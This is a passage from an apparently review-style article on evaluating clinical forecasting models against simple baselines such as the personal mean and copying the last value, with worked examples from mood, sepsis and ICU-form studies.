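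These numbers are for regression. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) notes that they may be slightly too high for penalised regression, but that random forests and similar methods may need substantially more data. Riley and colleagues cite simulations in which machine learning needed more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the formulas do not extend easily to repeated measurements from the same patients, which most mood and symptom studies use. It also distinguishes between a sample large enough to reach the target on average and one that reaches it with, say, 80% probability. At the break-even size, the model matches the mean only on average, and an unlucky set of patients will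 produce a model that does worse than the mean.

Most published models are still based on samples that are too small, according to Shamsutdinova and colleagues. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias for this reason.

### Personal models and the shortage of days

With repeated measurements, even 30 patients can provide 900 observations if each answers a daily questionnaire for 30 days. A pooled model, which uses the same weights for everyone, can learn from all of them, but it assumes that each predictor has the same relation to symptoms in every patient. If an evening out tends to improve one patient's mood and worsen another's, the pooled weight will be close to zero, even though going out helps predict both patients' moods. A personal model has separate weights for each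 patient, but only that patient's 30 days of data to estimate them from.

*Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016) tested personal models on 27 Dutch students. For six weeks, an app asked the students to rate their mood five times a day on a scale from 1 to 10. They also rated valence (how pleasant they felt) and arousal (how energetic they felt) from −2 to 2. A second app logged calls, text messages, screen time, app use, movement and photos. The study was an attempt to replicate a 2013 study by LiKamWa and colleagues, whose personal models had predicted 93% of mood scores to within a set margin.

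Each day had 53 candidate predictors, including the student's mood on the two previous days. An algorithm added the most useful predictor to a linear regression, then the next most useful, up to eight for a student with 42 days of data. The researchers tried two versions of this procedure, with different rules for choosing predictors. They compared both with the personal mean and with a regression on the previous two days' mood. The table shows mean squared errors from leave-one-out cross-validation.

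| Forecast | Mood | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal model, predictors chosen by cross-validation | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Personal model, predictors chosen by a penalised measure of fit | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Personal mean | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Mood on the previous two days | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The personal models' errors were 41% to 71% higher than the personal mean's, and all the differences were statistically significant. Including the day being tested in the personal mean could account for only about 6 percentage points of this gap, so the artefact that affected DeMasi and colleagues' comparison does not explain it. The models predicted 55% to 76% of scores to within half a point, which might have looked respectable without the baselines.

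Students supplied 35.5 days of valid data on average. By the break-even arithmetic, eight useless predictors, fixed in advance and fitted to 35 days, would raise the squared error by about a third. The actual increase was larger, probably because the algorithm searched 53 candidates for the eight that happened to fit best. The cross-validated error fell with every predictor the algorithm added, but it was no longer a fair test because the algorithm had used the same days to choose the predictors.

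More data might have helped. When the researchers retrained the models day by day, the gap between the models and the personal mean tended to narrow, but the trend was significant in only three of 12 comparisons. The study is strong evidence against selecting predictors this way from six weeks of data, but much weaker evidence that phone use contains no information about mood, because the method would probably have missed a modest signal.

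### A year of data from each patient

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested personal models under more favorable conditions. The study followed 15 German adults with recurrent depression for up to a year. Every evening, the participants rated two core symptoms from 0 to 10, and the models predicted the sum. A phone and a smartwatch supplied 130 predictors, covering movement, sleep, heart rate, voice, calls and app use. Eleven participants had enough data.

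The researchers trained an elastic net and a random forest for each person on at least 60 days of data, tested them on roughly the following month, and repeated this from many starting points. The baseline was the person's mean over the training period. In the table, a positive number means the model beat this baseline, and an asterisk marks models that did not meet the study's criterion for a significant improvement.

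| Participant | Elastic net, reduction in MAE | Random forest, reduction in MAE | Elastic net, gain in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.23 | 1.07 | 15.42 |
| F | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.65 |
| K | 0.22 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09* | 1.08 |
| J | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| O | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| M | 0.04* | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| H | −0.05* | −0.09* | −0.05 |
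| N | −0.09* | −0.33* | −0.07 |

The elastic net and the random forest each beat the baseline in eight of the 11 participants. Both beat it in seven, only the elastic net did in participant C, only the random forest did in M, and neither did in H and N. Most of the gains were small, and only those for I and F exceeded half a point on a scale from 0 to 20.

The gain of 15.42 in R² is possible, although R² cannot exceed 1, because the baseline's R² can be far below zero. Suppose a patient's mean over the training period is 10, but in the test month her scores have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2. Forecasting the old mean gives a mean squared error of 2 + 36 = 38 and an R² of 1 − 38/2 = −18. Forecasting 5 every day gives a mean squared error of 3 and an R² of −0.5. R² rises by 17.5, although the second forecast is also constant and its R² is still below zero. Schreynemackers and colleagues confirm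 that participant I's baseline had a strongly negative R², and they advise against reading the gain as explained variance.

In the example, a moving average or the last value would also have followed the patient's improvement, but the study included neither. Its predictors included the time since the start of the study, which the researchers suspect the elastic nets used to follow gradual changes in symptoms. The largest gains may therefore show that the training mean was out of date, not that the sensors could forecast a bad day.

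The p-values are also too small, because the researchers resampled the test periods as if they were independent when many of them overlapped. The original plan required an R² of at least 0.30 and an MAE below 1 point. No participant met both conditions, so the researchers replaced them with the comparison against the mean. Even so, the improvements for several participants are too consistent to dismiss, and adding a moving average to the analysis would show how many of them remain.

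### Pooled models and unfamiliar patients

A pooled model has more data, but its weights may not suit a patient outside the training set. *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* (Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues, 2024) tested this with speech. Depressed patients in a German hospital underwent sleep deprivation therapy, which involves staying awake for about 36 hours and often relieves depression quickly but briefly. For up to 26 days, they rated their symptoms two or three times a day and recorded short videos about how they felt. The researchers extracted 89 features of the voice, such as pitch and speaking rate, from 710 recordings by 22 patients.

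When the test patients were new to the models, R² was negative for every model. In five-fold cross-validation, the best models had an MAE of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.50 for a baseline that gave everyone the same value. With one patient left out at a time, the MAE was 0.54 for the best models and 0.56 for the baseline. The models also failed when tested on the later half of the recordings, with an R² of at most 0.08. This was mostly another test on new patients, because recruitment took three years and only three patients had recordings in both halves.

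The models succeeded only when the researchers divided each patient's recordings between the training and test data. When they divided the recordings at random, the best model, a random forest, reached an R² of 0.305. When they assigned alternate recordings to training and testing, XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.339. Hartnagel and colleagues call this a 17-fold increase over an earlier analysis of the same data, in which mixed-effects models with three speech features explained 2% of the variance. But the ratio means little because the earlier analysis calculated R² differently.

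More importantly, the researchers never compared the models with the personal mean. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.47, so forecasting each patient's true mean would give an R² of about 0.47. Using a mean estimated from half of a patient's recordings, about 16 on average, should still give roughly 0.44. By this estimate, XGBoost's skill against the personal mean was about −0.17. The model may have learned to recognise the patients' voices and forecast their usual levels, which is possible whenever the same patients appear in the training and test data. The speech features might still help to track changes within a patient, but XGBoost's R² of 0.339 is not evidence that they do.

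The same problem can occur between whole groups of patients. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, *Science*, 2024) used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, in which 1,513 patients had the necessary data. They trained elastic nets on 217 predictors from the start of treatment, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict who would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, so a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone scores 0.50.

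| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests significantly above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is ordinary overfitting. The further fall to 0.54 shows that cross-validation within a trial overestimated performance on patients in other trials, even though the trials used the same symptom scale and similar procedures. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the patient groups differed, the trials did not collect the most useful information, or outcomes depended on details of each trial. Random forests showed the same pattern.

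Combining four trials did not help. Too few data and real differences between trials could both have contributed, and the study cannot separate them. The combined training sets had only 1,032 to 1,414 patients, while the shrinkage formula gives a required sample of about 8,600 even if the 217 predictors explained 20% of the variance. The patients were also new, with no earlier treatment outcomes to average, so predicting their outcomes is a different task from forecasting a known patient's next score.

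### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the average weights from all patients, then lets each patient's weights depart from them as far as that patient's data justify. Mixed-effects models are the most common way to do this. Weights stay close to the average for a patient with few days of data and move closer to those of a personal model as the number of days grows. LiKamWa and colleagues proposed a similar hybrid in 2013, but Asselbergs and colleagues did not have time to try it.

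An example shows how much this can help. Suppose predictors explain 5% of the variance within patients, with 1% coming from effects that all patients share and 4% from differences between patients in those effects. Each patient has 30 days of data, and there are enough patients to estimate the average weights almost perfectly. Each cell gives the expected skill against the personal mean, and all three models start from that mean.

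| Model | One predictor | Ten predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled weights | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Personal weights | 0.015 | −0.478 |
| Partially pooled weights | 0.031 | 0.013 |

Partial pooling is best in both columns. With one predictor, it gains about twice as much as a personal model. With ten, it avoids the personal model's sharp drop in accuracy but barely improves on the pooled weights, because 30 days of data are too few to estimate ten separate effects well. The gains are small throughout because the predictors explain only 5%. The calculation also uses the ideal amount of pooling, which researchers would have to estimate.

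Partial pooling makes a fair comparison harder, because a mixed-effects model usually has an intercept for each patient, a constant that sets the patient's usual level. Without other predictors, the estimated intercept is

population mean + w × (personal mean − population mean),

where w is the between-patient variance divided by the sum of that variance and the within-patient variance per past score. With a between-patient variance of 100, a within-patient variance of 25 and five past scores, w is 100 ÷ (100 + 25/5), or 0.95. For the invented patient, whose first five scores averaged 13 when the population mean was 7, the intercept would be 12.7. It is the personal mean under another name, moved slightly towards everyone else's, so a fair comparison credits it to the baseline and not to the phone sensors or speech features.

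The partially pooled intercept can predict better than the personal mean. In this example, with only one past score per patient, repeating that score has an expected squared error of 50, while the intercept has 45. A mixed-effects model with no predictors could therefore show a skill of 0.10 against the personal mean. The right baseline for a mixed-effects model is the same model with its predictors removed, fitted to the same past scores.

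## Weak predictors and outcomes that seldom change

Refitting a model on a patient's history alone shows how much the other predictors add. They often add far less than their correlation with the outcome suggests, because the patient's past scores already contain much of the same information.

### What a predictor adds to past scores

Suppose a clinic forecasts each patient's next symptom score from the patient's past average, and wants to know whether the dose of their medicine would improve the forecast. The dose has a correlation of 0.6 with the next score, because doctors prescribe higher doses to patients who are more ill. On its own, it would explain 36% of the variance. But the past average has a correlation of 0.9 with the next score and 0.65 with the dose. What matters is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the parts of the dose and the next score that the past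 average does not predict:

(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.65) ÷ √[(1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.65²)] = 0.045.

The dose therefore explains only 0.045², or 0.2%, of the variance that the past average leaves unexplained.

A predictor that varies within patients can be more useful than its overall correlation with the outcome would suggest. Suppose that the sleep a patient lost last night, compared with their usual night, has a correlation of 0.2 with how far today's score is above their mean. If the intraclass correlation is 0.8, only a fifth of the total variance is within patients, so lost sleep has a correlation of 0.2 × √0.2, or 0.09, with scores across the whole group. A researcher who ranked predictors by overall correlation would choose the dose, although lost sleep explains about 20 times as much of the remaining variance.

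Even so, lost sleep explains only 4% of that variance, and adding it to the forecast reduces the RMSE by only about 2%. A predictor that has a correlation of r with the remaining variation reduces the mean squared error by a fraction r², which multiplies the RMSE by √(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.2, this is √0.96, or about 0.98. The table applies the formula to a personal mean with an RMSE of 5 points.

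| Correlation with the remaining variation | Remaining variance explained | Reduction in RMSE | New RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 4.97 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.0% | 4.90 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.6% | 4.77 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13.4% | 4.33 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 28.6% | 3.57 |

Halving the error would take a correlation of 0.87.

Several weak predictors can add up if each contributes something different. Five unrelated predictors with correlations of 0.2 would together explain 20% of the remaining variance and reduce the RMSE by 11%. But predictors from the same phone or the same blood sample usually overlap. If each pair of the five had a correlation of 0.5, they would explain only 7% and reduce the RMSE by 3%.

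### Why a significant association can be useless

Researchers often choose predictors because their association with the outcome is statistically significant. But with enough patients, even a tiny association has a small p-value. In a study of 10,000 patients, a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below 0.000001, but the predictor explains only 0.25% of the variance and would reduce an RMSE of 5.00 points to 4.99.

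If the predictor were a gene variant carried by half of the patients, with a correlation of 0.05, the two groups' average scores would differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen carrier would score higher than a randomly chosen non-carrier about 53% of the time. That difference could interest a biologist, but knowing a patient's group would hardly change the forecast.

A different problem in small studies is that significant results exaggerate weak correlations. With 100 patients, a correlation must be at least about 0.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.1, only studies that overestimate it by a factor of at least about two will report a significant result, and their readers will expect the predictor to explain 4% of the variance instead of 1%. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a review of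 methods for choosing predictors, warns of both problems.

Statistical significance is some reassurance that a predictor will improve forecasts. A single predictor with a true correlation of r needs about 1 ÷ r² observations to forecast as well as the mean, by the break-even formula in the previous section. A typical study needs about four times that many for the association to reach significance. If researchers chose the predictor in advance and have enough data to detect it reliably, it will probably improve forecasts a little, but the p-value doesn't indicate whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

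### Hundreds of life outcomes

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much thousands of predictors add to a single good one. The researchers used a survey of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, an unusually high share of them to unmarried mothers. They used more than 15,000 possible predictors, drawn from data covering birth to age 9, to forecast 484 outcomes at age 15, including the children's health, school records and family income.

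For each outcome, the researchers trained up to 15,160 models on data from at most 2,121 families. They chose the best model by cross-validation, then tested it on families not used to train or choose it. The median R² across outcomes, measured against the population mean, was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes it was zero or less, so the chosen model predicted no better than the mean.

The researchers then compared each model with a regression on only the predictor that had the strongest linear association with the outcome. They defined skill as the model's R² minus the regression's R². The median skill was 0.01, and skill was negative for 31% of outcomes, though not necessarily the same 31% as above. Even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, with a median R² of 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. The one-predictor regression was among the models they could have chosen, so negative skill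 means that cross-validation picked a worse one. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between so many models with limited data.

The table shows some of the health outcomes. The last column converts the results to the skill score used in earlier sections, with the one-predictor regression as the baseline.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² of one predictor | Skill score |
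|---|---|---|---|
| Height, measured | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Body mass index, measured | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Autism diagnosis | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Waist | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Ear infection in the past year | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Seizure diagnosis | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

The confidence intervals for waist and seizures are wide, so these two models may not be worse than the simple regression. For height, the machine-learning model's apparent advantage came from the child's own history, which the simple regression left out. The regression's only predictor was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, its R² rose from 0.33 to 0.62, the same as the chosen model's.

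The study used survey data rather than clinical data, and its forecasts looked six years ahead. Many of the questions for teenagers, such as those about dating and school grades, had never been asked before, so there were no past answers to use. A clinic that forecasts next week's symptoms has a very different task, so the median skill of 0.01 does not estimate how well its model would do. The study does show that trying thousands of models does not make up for the lack of an informative predictor.

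### Predictors that reveal what a clinician suspects

In a hospital, a useful forecast has to add to both the patient's past measurements and what clinicians already know. Whether it adds to clinicians' knowledge is harder to test, because the records contain traces of their judgment. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. An order for the test suggests that a clinician suspects a heart attack, whatever the result. A model that learns from such orders may predict deaths accurately without telling the clinician anything new.

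Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well clinicians' actions alone predict outcomes, using billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received on the first day, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers added basic facts such as age and type of admission, and compared their models with published models that used full medical records.

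| Outcome | AUC with first-day billing records | AUC with full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models came close without using any measurements of the patient's body, so a high AUC does not necessarily mean that a model has captured the patient's physiology. But this result does not prove that the full-record models relied on clinicians' orders, because test results and test orders can carry much of the same information. The comparison is also rough, because the published models came from two other hospitals and some of the billing models' accuracy came from age and the other basic facts.

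According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day clinicians order a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. Hospitals collect most samples early in the morning, so a test at an unusual hour often means a clinician is worried about the patient.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the problem more directly. They evaluated an early version of the Epic sepsis model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 77,582 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted all its predictions up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat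 it, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

The model's use of clinicians' actions may explain only part of the fall in AUC. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it had reached before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score. An earlier cut-off for the sepsis patients increases this imbalance, which could lower the AUC even for a model that ignored clinicians' orders.

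A newer version of the program did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Many of the encounters were short emergency visits by low-risk patients, which makes a high AUC easier to reach. Still, the AUC was only slightly lower before those orders, which shows that a sepsis model can work before clinicians act.

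A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on which action counts as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, under one common definition of sepsis, leaving out predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics did not reduce the AUC, but leaving out those made after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

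Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that the usual checks for leaked information will not find this problem, because the order is already in the record at the forecast time and the model is allowed to use it. If a model's purpose is to alert clinicians before they notice a change, Yang and colleagues recommend testing it on predictions from before the first recorded sign of suspicion.

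### Copying yesterday's form

When an outcome seldom changes, other predictors may add almost no information beyond its latest value. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, by Marius Fracarolli and Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University, reports an extreme case. Physicians in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim complete a daily form about each patient, which covers general judgments such as the working diagnosis, the sites of any infection, and the condition of eight organ systems. The researchers tried to forecast 45 items on the next day's form, using 29,715 pairs of consecutive days from 2,694 patients.

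The test included 539 patients and 281,952 cells, where a cell is one item for one patient on one day. Of these cells, 10,754 (3.81%) differed from the day before, so a forecast that copied the previous day's form was correct for 96.19% of cells.

The researchers compared copying with several alternatives. One rule copied everything but changed "new" organ problems to "acute", because "new" on this form means that the problem first appeared within the past 24 hours, so it can't apply two days in a row. A transition table gave the most common next answer for each item, based on its current answer. The researchers also trained neural networks on the form and on 24 hours of data for 107 clinical variables.

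The most successful network had a gate, which sets how much weight each item's prediction gives to the network's own forecast and how much to the rule. If the gate always gave the rule full weight, the network would be exactly as accurate as the rule. It can do worse only by giving weight to its own forecast for items where the rule is more accurate.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed cells correct | Unchanged cells wrongly changed |
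|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 96.19% | 0.8705 | 0% | 0% |
| Copy with the rule | 96.32% | 0.8711 | 3.49% | 0% |
| Transition table | 96.34% | 0.8681 | 7.23% | 0.13% |
| Network without a gate | 93.39% | 0.8033 | 20.74% | 3.73% |
| Network with a gate over the rule | 96.09% | 0.8730 | 4.43% | 0.27% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over the possible answers to each item and then over the items, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The gated network had the best macro-F1, but it was less accurate than copying.

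### Why small mistakes cancel large gains

A short calculation explains the accuracy figures. Let r be the share of cells that change, A the model's accuracy on those cells, and F its false-change rate, the share of unchanged cells that it wrongly changes. The model is correct on a share rA of all cells because it forecasts a change correctly, and on a share (1 − r)(1 − F) because it correctly leaves a cell alone. Copying is correct on all the unchanged cells and none of the others, a share of 1 − r. Subtracting gives

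accuracy gain over copying = r × A − (1 − r) × F.

For the gated network, this is 0.0381 × 0.0443 − 0.9619 × 0.0027 = −0.0009. The table gives 0.9609 − 0.9619 = −0.0010, which differs only by rounding. In every 10,000 cells, the network correctly forecasts about 17 of the 381 changes but gets about 26 of the 9,619 unchanged cells wrong, all of which copying forecasts correctly.

A model gains accuracy only if A is more than (1 − r) ÷ r times as large as F, or about 25 times here. The ratio is 16 for the gated network and 56 for the transition table. The network without a gate gets a fifth of all changes right, but its ratio is below 6. In every 10,000 cells, it corrects about 79 and introduces errors in 359.

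That network has some information about where changes occur, since changing cells at random would not give a ratio of almost 6. But much of that information may be about the items rather than the patients. The physician's rating of the patient's development over the past day changes on 30% of days, while some items about chronic conditions change on fewer than 0.2%. Fracarolli and Riezler built a simple score for the chance that a cell will change, using only the item and its current answer. The score had an AUC of 0.83 over all cells, but using the item alone gave 0.79. Within a single item, the score's average AUC was 0.65. The score therefore looks good largely because items differ in how often they change, just as pooled seizure forecasts looked good because patients differ in how often they have seizures.

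Rare changes are only part of the difficulty. The rating of the patient's development changed often, but the gated network got only 1.6% of those changes right. On the daily rating of severity, which changes on 22% of days, it got 1.2% right. It seems that either the clinical variables carry little information about these judgments or the gate departed from the rule too rarely.

Accuracy can also fail to reflect how well a model estimates the chance of change. Suppose a cell has a 20% chance of changing, five times the average. The most probable answer is still the old one, so a model that correctly identifies the higher risk will make the same forecast as copying the old answer. A hospital that wants a list of answers for physicians to review should score the model's probabilities instead.

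### How much of the gain survives

The gated network's macro-F1 was 0.0019 higher than the rule's (95% confidence interval 0.0006 to 0.0031). The whole gain came from the eight items that record whether an organ problem is new or acute. On the other 37 items, the network did slightly worse than the rule. Two choices in the analysis also mattered.

One is the forecast time. In the main analysis, the clinical data overlapped the period the new form describes. When the researchers used only data from before the previous form's reference time, the gain shrank to 0.0001 (interval −0.0006 to 0.0008).

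The network's gain also depends on which cells are counted. If a physician records that a patient has no organ problems, the answers to many of the more detailed items follow automatically. The researchers filled in these answers, which made up 68.5% of the cells. Counting only the answers physicians had entered reduced the gain to zero. With both this change and the previous one, the network was very slightly worse than the rule.

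Neither way of counting is clearly right. Leaving out the filled-in cells raises the share of cells that change from 3.81% to 5.96%, but it discards about half of the changes, including some in which a problem first appears. Fracarolli and Riezler would use all cells for the main result and report the other count beside it. The network was less accurate than the rule under both counts.

### Pretrained time-series models

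Companies and universities have recently trained large models on many kinds of time series, so that the models can forecast a new series without further training. Fracarolli and Riezler tested Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, two such models from Amazon, and an open-source reproduction of MIRA, a model for medical data. Each received up to seven days of a patient's earlier answers. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the models by training them further on data from this hospital.

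| Model | Accuracy | Changed cells correct | Cells that match copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 96.19% | 0% | 100% |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 95.99% | 0.70% | 99.7% |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 96.01% | 1.18% | 99.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 95.70% | 1.93% | 99.3% |
| MIRA | 95.00% | 4.33% | 98.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt, small, fine-tuned | 96.19% | 0.00% | 100.0% |
| MIRA, fine-tuned | 96.07% | 6.95% | 99.3% |

None of them beat copying. The fine-tuned Chronos-Bolt differed from it on just 2 of the 281,952 cells.

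The researchers' method of turning forecasts into answers could hide anything the fine-tuned model had learned beyond copying the old answer. The models produce a range of possible numbers, and the researchers took the median and rounded it to the nearest answer. Whenever the old answer has a probability above 50%, the median is the old answer. A model that assigned the correct probability to every change would therefore still copy the old answer in nearly every cell.

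Fracarolli and Riezler checked how much this mattered by fitting a regression that chose an answer from the whole range of Chronos-Bolt's forecasts. The share of changes that it got right rose from 1.18% to 9.51%, though overall accuracy fell slightly, to 95.94%. When they gave the same kind of regression only the current answer, it got 7.23% of changes right and had an accuracy of 96.34%, the same as the transition table. Adding the forecasts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 96.33%. It raised macro-F1 by 0.0006 and slightly lowered the share of changes that the regression got right, so nearly all the useful information was in the current answer.

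These results come from one form in one hospital, and the models were built for numbers rather than categories. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern outside medicine, with fine-tuned pretrained models not consistently much better on unfamiliar data than smaller models built for the task. But copying is sometimes easier to beat. In *TwinWeaver* (2026), a language model trained on the records of cancer patients forecast more accurately than copying and two versions of Chronos in all 20 types of cancer studied.

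### Stable patients or copied answers

In Mannheim, 96.19% of the answers may have stayed the same because the patients' conditions were stable from one day to the next. The physicians may also have left some answers in place without reconsidering them, because the tablet form displays their own previous entries.

The records cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that in one hospital 3.81% of the true answers change each day and physicians record every change. In another, 10% change, many of them only briefly, but physicians leave the old answer in place for 62% of those changes. Both hospitals would record changes in 3.8% of answers. In the second hospital, a model that correctly detected a change in a patient's condition would often be scored as wrong, because the form would still show the old answer.

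The share of recorded changes stayed between 3.8% and 4.0% from 2016 to 2022, even though patients in the last part of that period were much sicker. Copied answers could explain such a steady rate, but so could patients who stayed severely ill.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for laboratory tests. Clinicians decide who gets a test, so the records reflect both the patient's condition and the clinician's decision. Comparing records from several hospitals can, given some further assumptions, disprove the claim that a disease works the same way everywhere, but cannot establish it. Taking some measurements from every patient can help, as can deliberately varying who gets tested.

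A similar experiment could show whether answers stay the same because patients are stable or because previous answers are copied. The hospital could hide the previous entries on randomly chosen days. If more answers changed on those days, displaying the previous entries must normally keep some answers the same. Some of the extra changes would be measurement error, which the hospital could estimate by having two physicians complete blank forms for the same patient on the same day.

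## How often models fail and where they succeed

In Mannheim, no neural network was more accurate than copying the previous day's form. The frequency of such failures across medicine is unknown. No review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many clinical forecasting studies report a simple baseline, or how many of their models beat it.

### What reviews have counted

Recent reviews mostly don't count how often models beat a simple forecast. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* covers 38 studies, 19 of which made forecasts for whole populations. Only three of those 19 explicitly tested their forecasts on a later period than the training data. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* covers 14 studies of a blood-thinning drug whose dose is hard to set. Half of them tested their models on independent data, and half reported a mean absolute error. The closest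 figure to a count of models that beat a simple forecast is still DeMasi and colleagues' 77%, which is from 2017 and covers only mood and stress.

Counting the papers that report a baseline would not be enough either, because a published baseline can be wrong. In *Multivariate time-series forecasting of liver biomarkers from longitudinal lifestyle data*, Mila and Ray (2026) forecast seven blood-test results for people with fatty liver disease, using diet, activity and up to three earlier results. They calculated the last-value forecast, noted its "poor overall performance", and used one of their own neural networks as the baseline instead. For the liver enzyme AST, the last-value forecast had an RMSE of 1,711, which is 57 times the standard deviation of the true values.

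Copying the last value can hardly do so badly. If the mean and variance stay the same, its expected RMSE is at most two standard deviations, even if successive values have a correlation of −1. A scaling mistake is a likely explanation. The researchers had standardised their data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they converted the baseline's forecasts back to the original units twice, a typical albumin value of 4.0 would become about 6.0, and a typical value of 79 for the enzyme ALP would become about 3,000. The resulting errors, about 2.0 and 2,900, are close to the reported averages of 2.1 and 3,080.

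A correct last-value forecast might have been competitive. Mila and Ray consider a model reliable if its R² is above 0.2 and its RMSE is below one standard deviation. A last-value forecast has an R² of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between successive results, so it would pass both tests if ρ were above 0.6. A reviewer would probably be wrong to count this paper as a victory over a simple baseline.

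### Two opposite biases

Even a careful count of published studies could overstate how often models succeed. Researchers whose model loses to a simple forecast may not publish it, or may publish it without the comparison. Suppose that half of 100 models beat the patient's average, and that researchers publish 80% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. The literature would then contain 40 successes and 15 failures, an apparent success rate of 73%.

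Research on the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, shows a hint of this bias. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* combines trials that tested whether using the program shortens episodes of low pressure. Its funnel plot, which compares each trial's result with its precision, is lopsided. That can happen when small trials with disappointing results stay unpublished, though small trials may also differ from large ones in other ways. The plot is only indirect evidence about forecasting, because it concerns the benefit of the warnings, not their accuracy.

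Papers written to expose a failure have the opposite bias, because they have to use an example where the failure occurs. The moods that DeMasi and colleagues studied changed little from day today, as did the entries on the daily form that Fracarolli and Riezler studied. Such outcomes demonstrate the problem well but are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. Fracarolli and Riezler add that their result does not establish that the assessments are unpredictable.

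Nobody knows which bias is larger, so counting published successes and failures does not show how often models fail. A better estimate would come from following up every study whose protocol researchers registered before seeing any results, whether or not they published the findings.

### Vital signs over 12 hours

Some forecasts do beat simple ones. In *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, Magnus Ross and colleagues at University College London wanted to find patients who could safely change from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. They used a neural process, a neural network that can handle irregular measurements and predicts a range of likely values. It forecast five vital signs over the next 12 hours for patients in a group of London hospitals and in intensive care in Boston. The table compares its mean absolute error with that of a forecast that repeats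 the last measured value.

| Vital sign | London, last value | London, model | Reduction | Boston, last value | Boston, model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 8.79 | 7.58 | 14% | 9.17 | 8.32 | 9% |
| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 1.97 | 1.71 | 13% | 4.09 | 3.40 | 17% |
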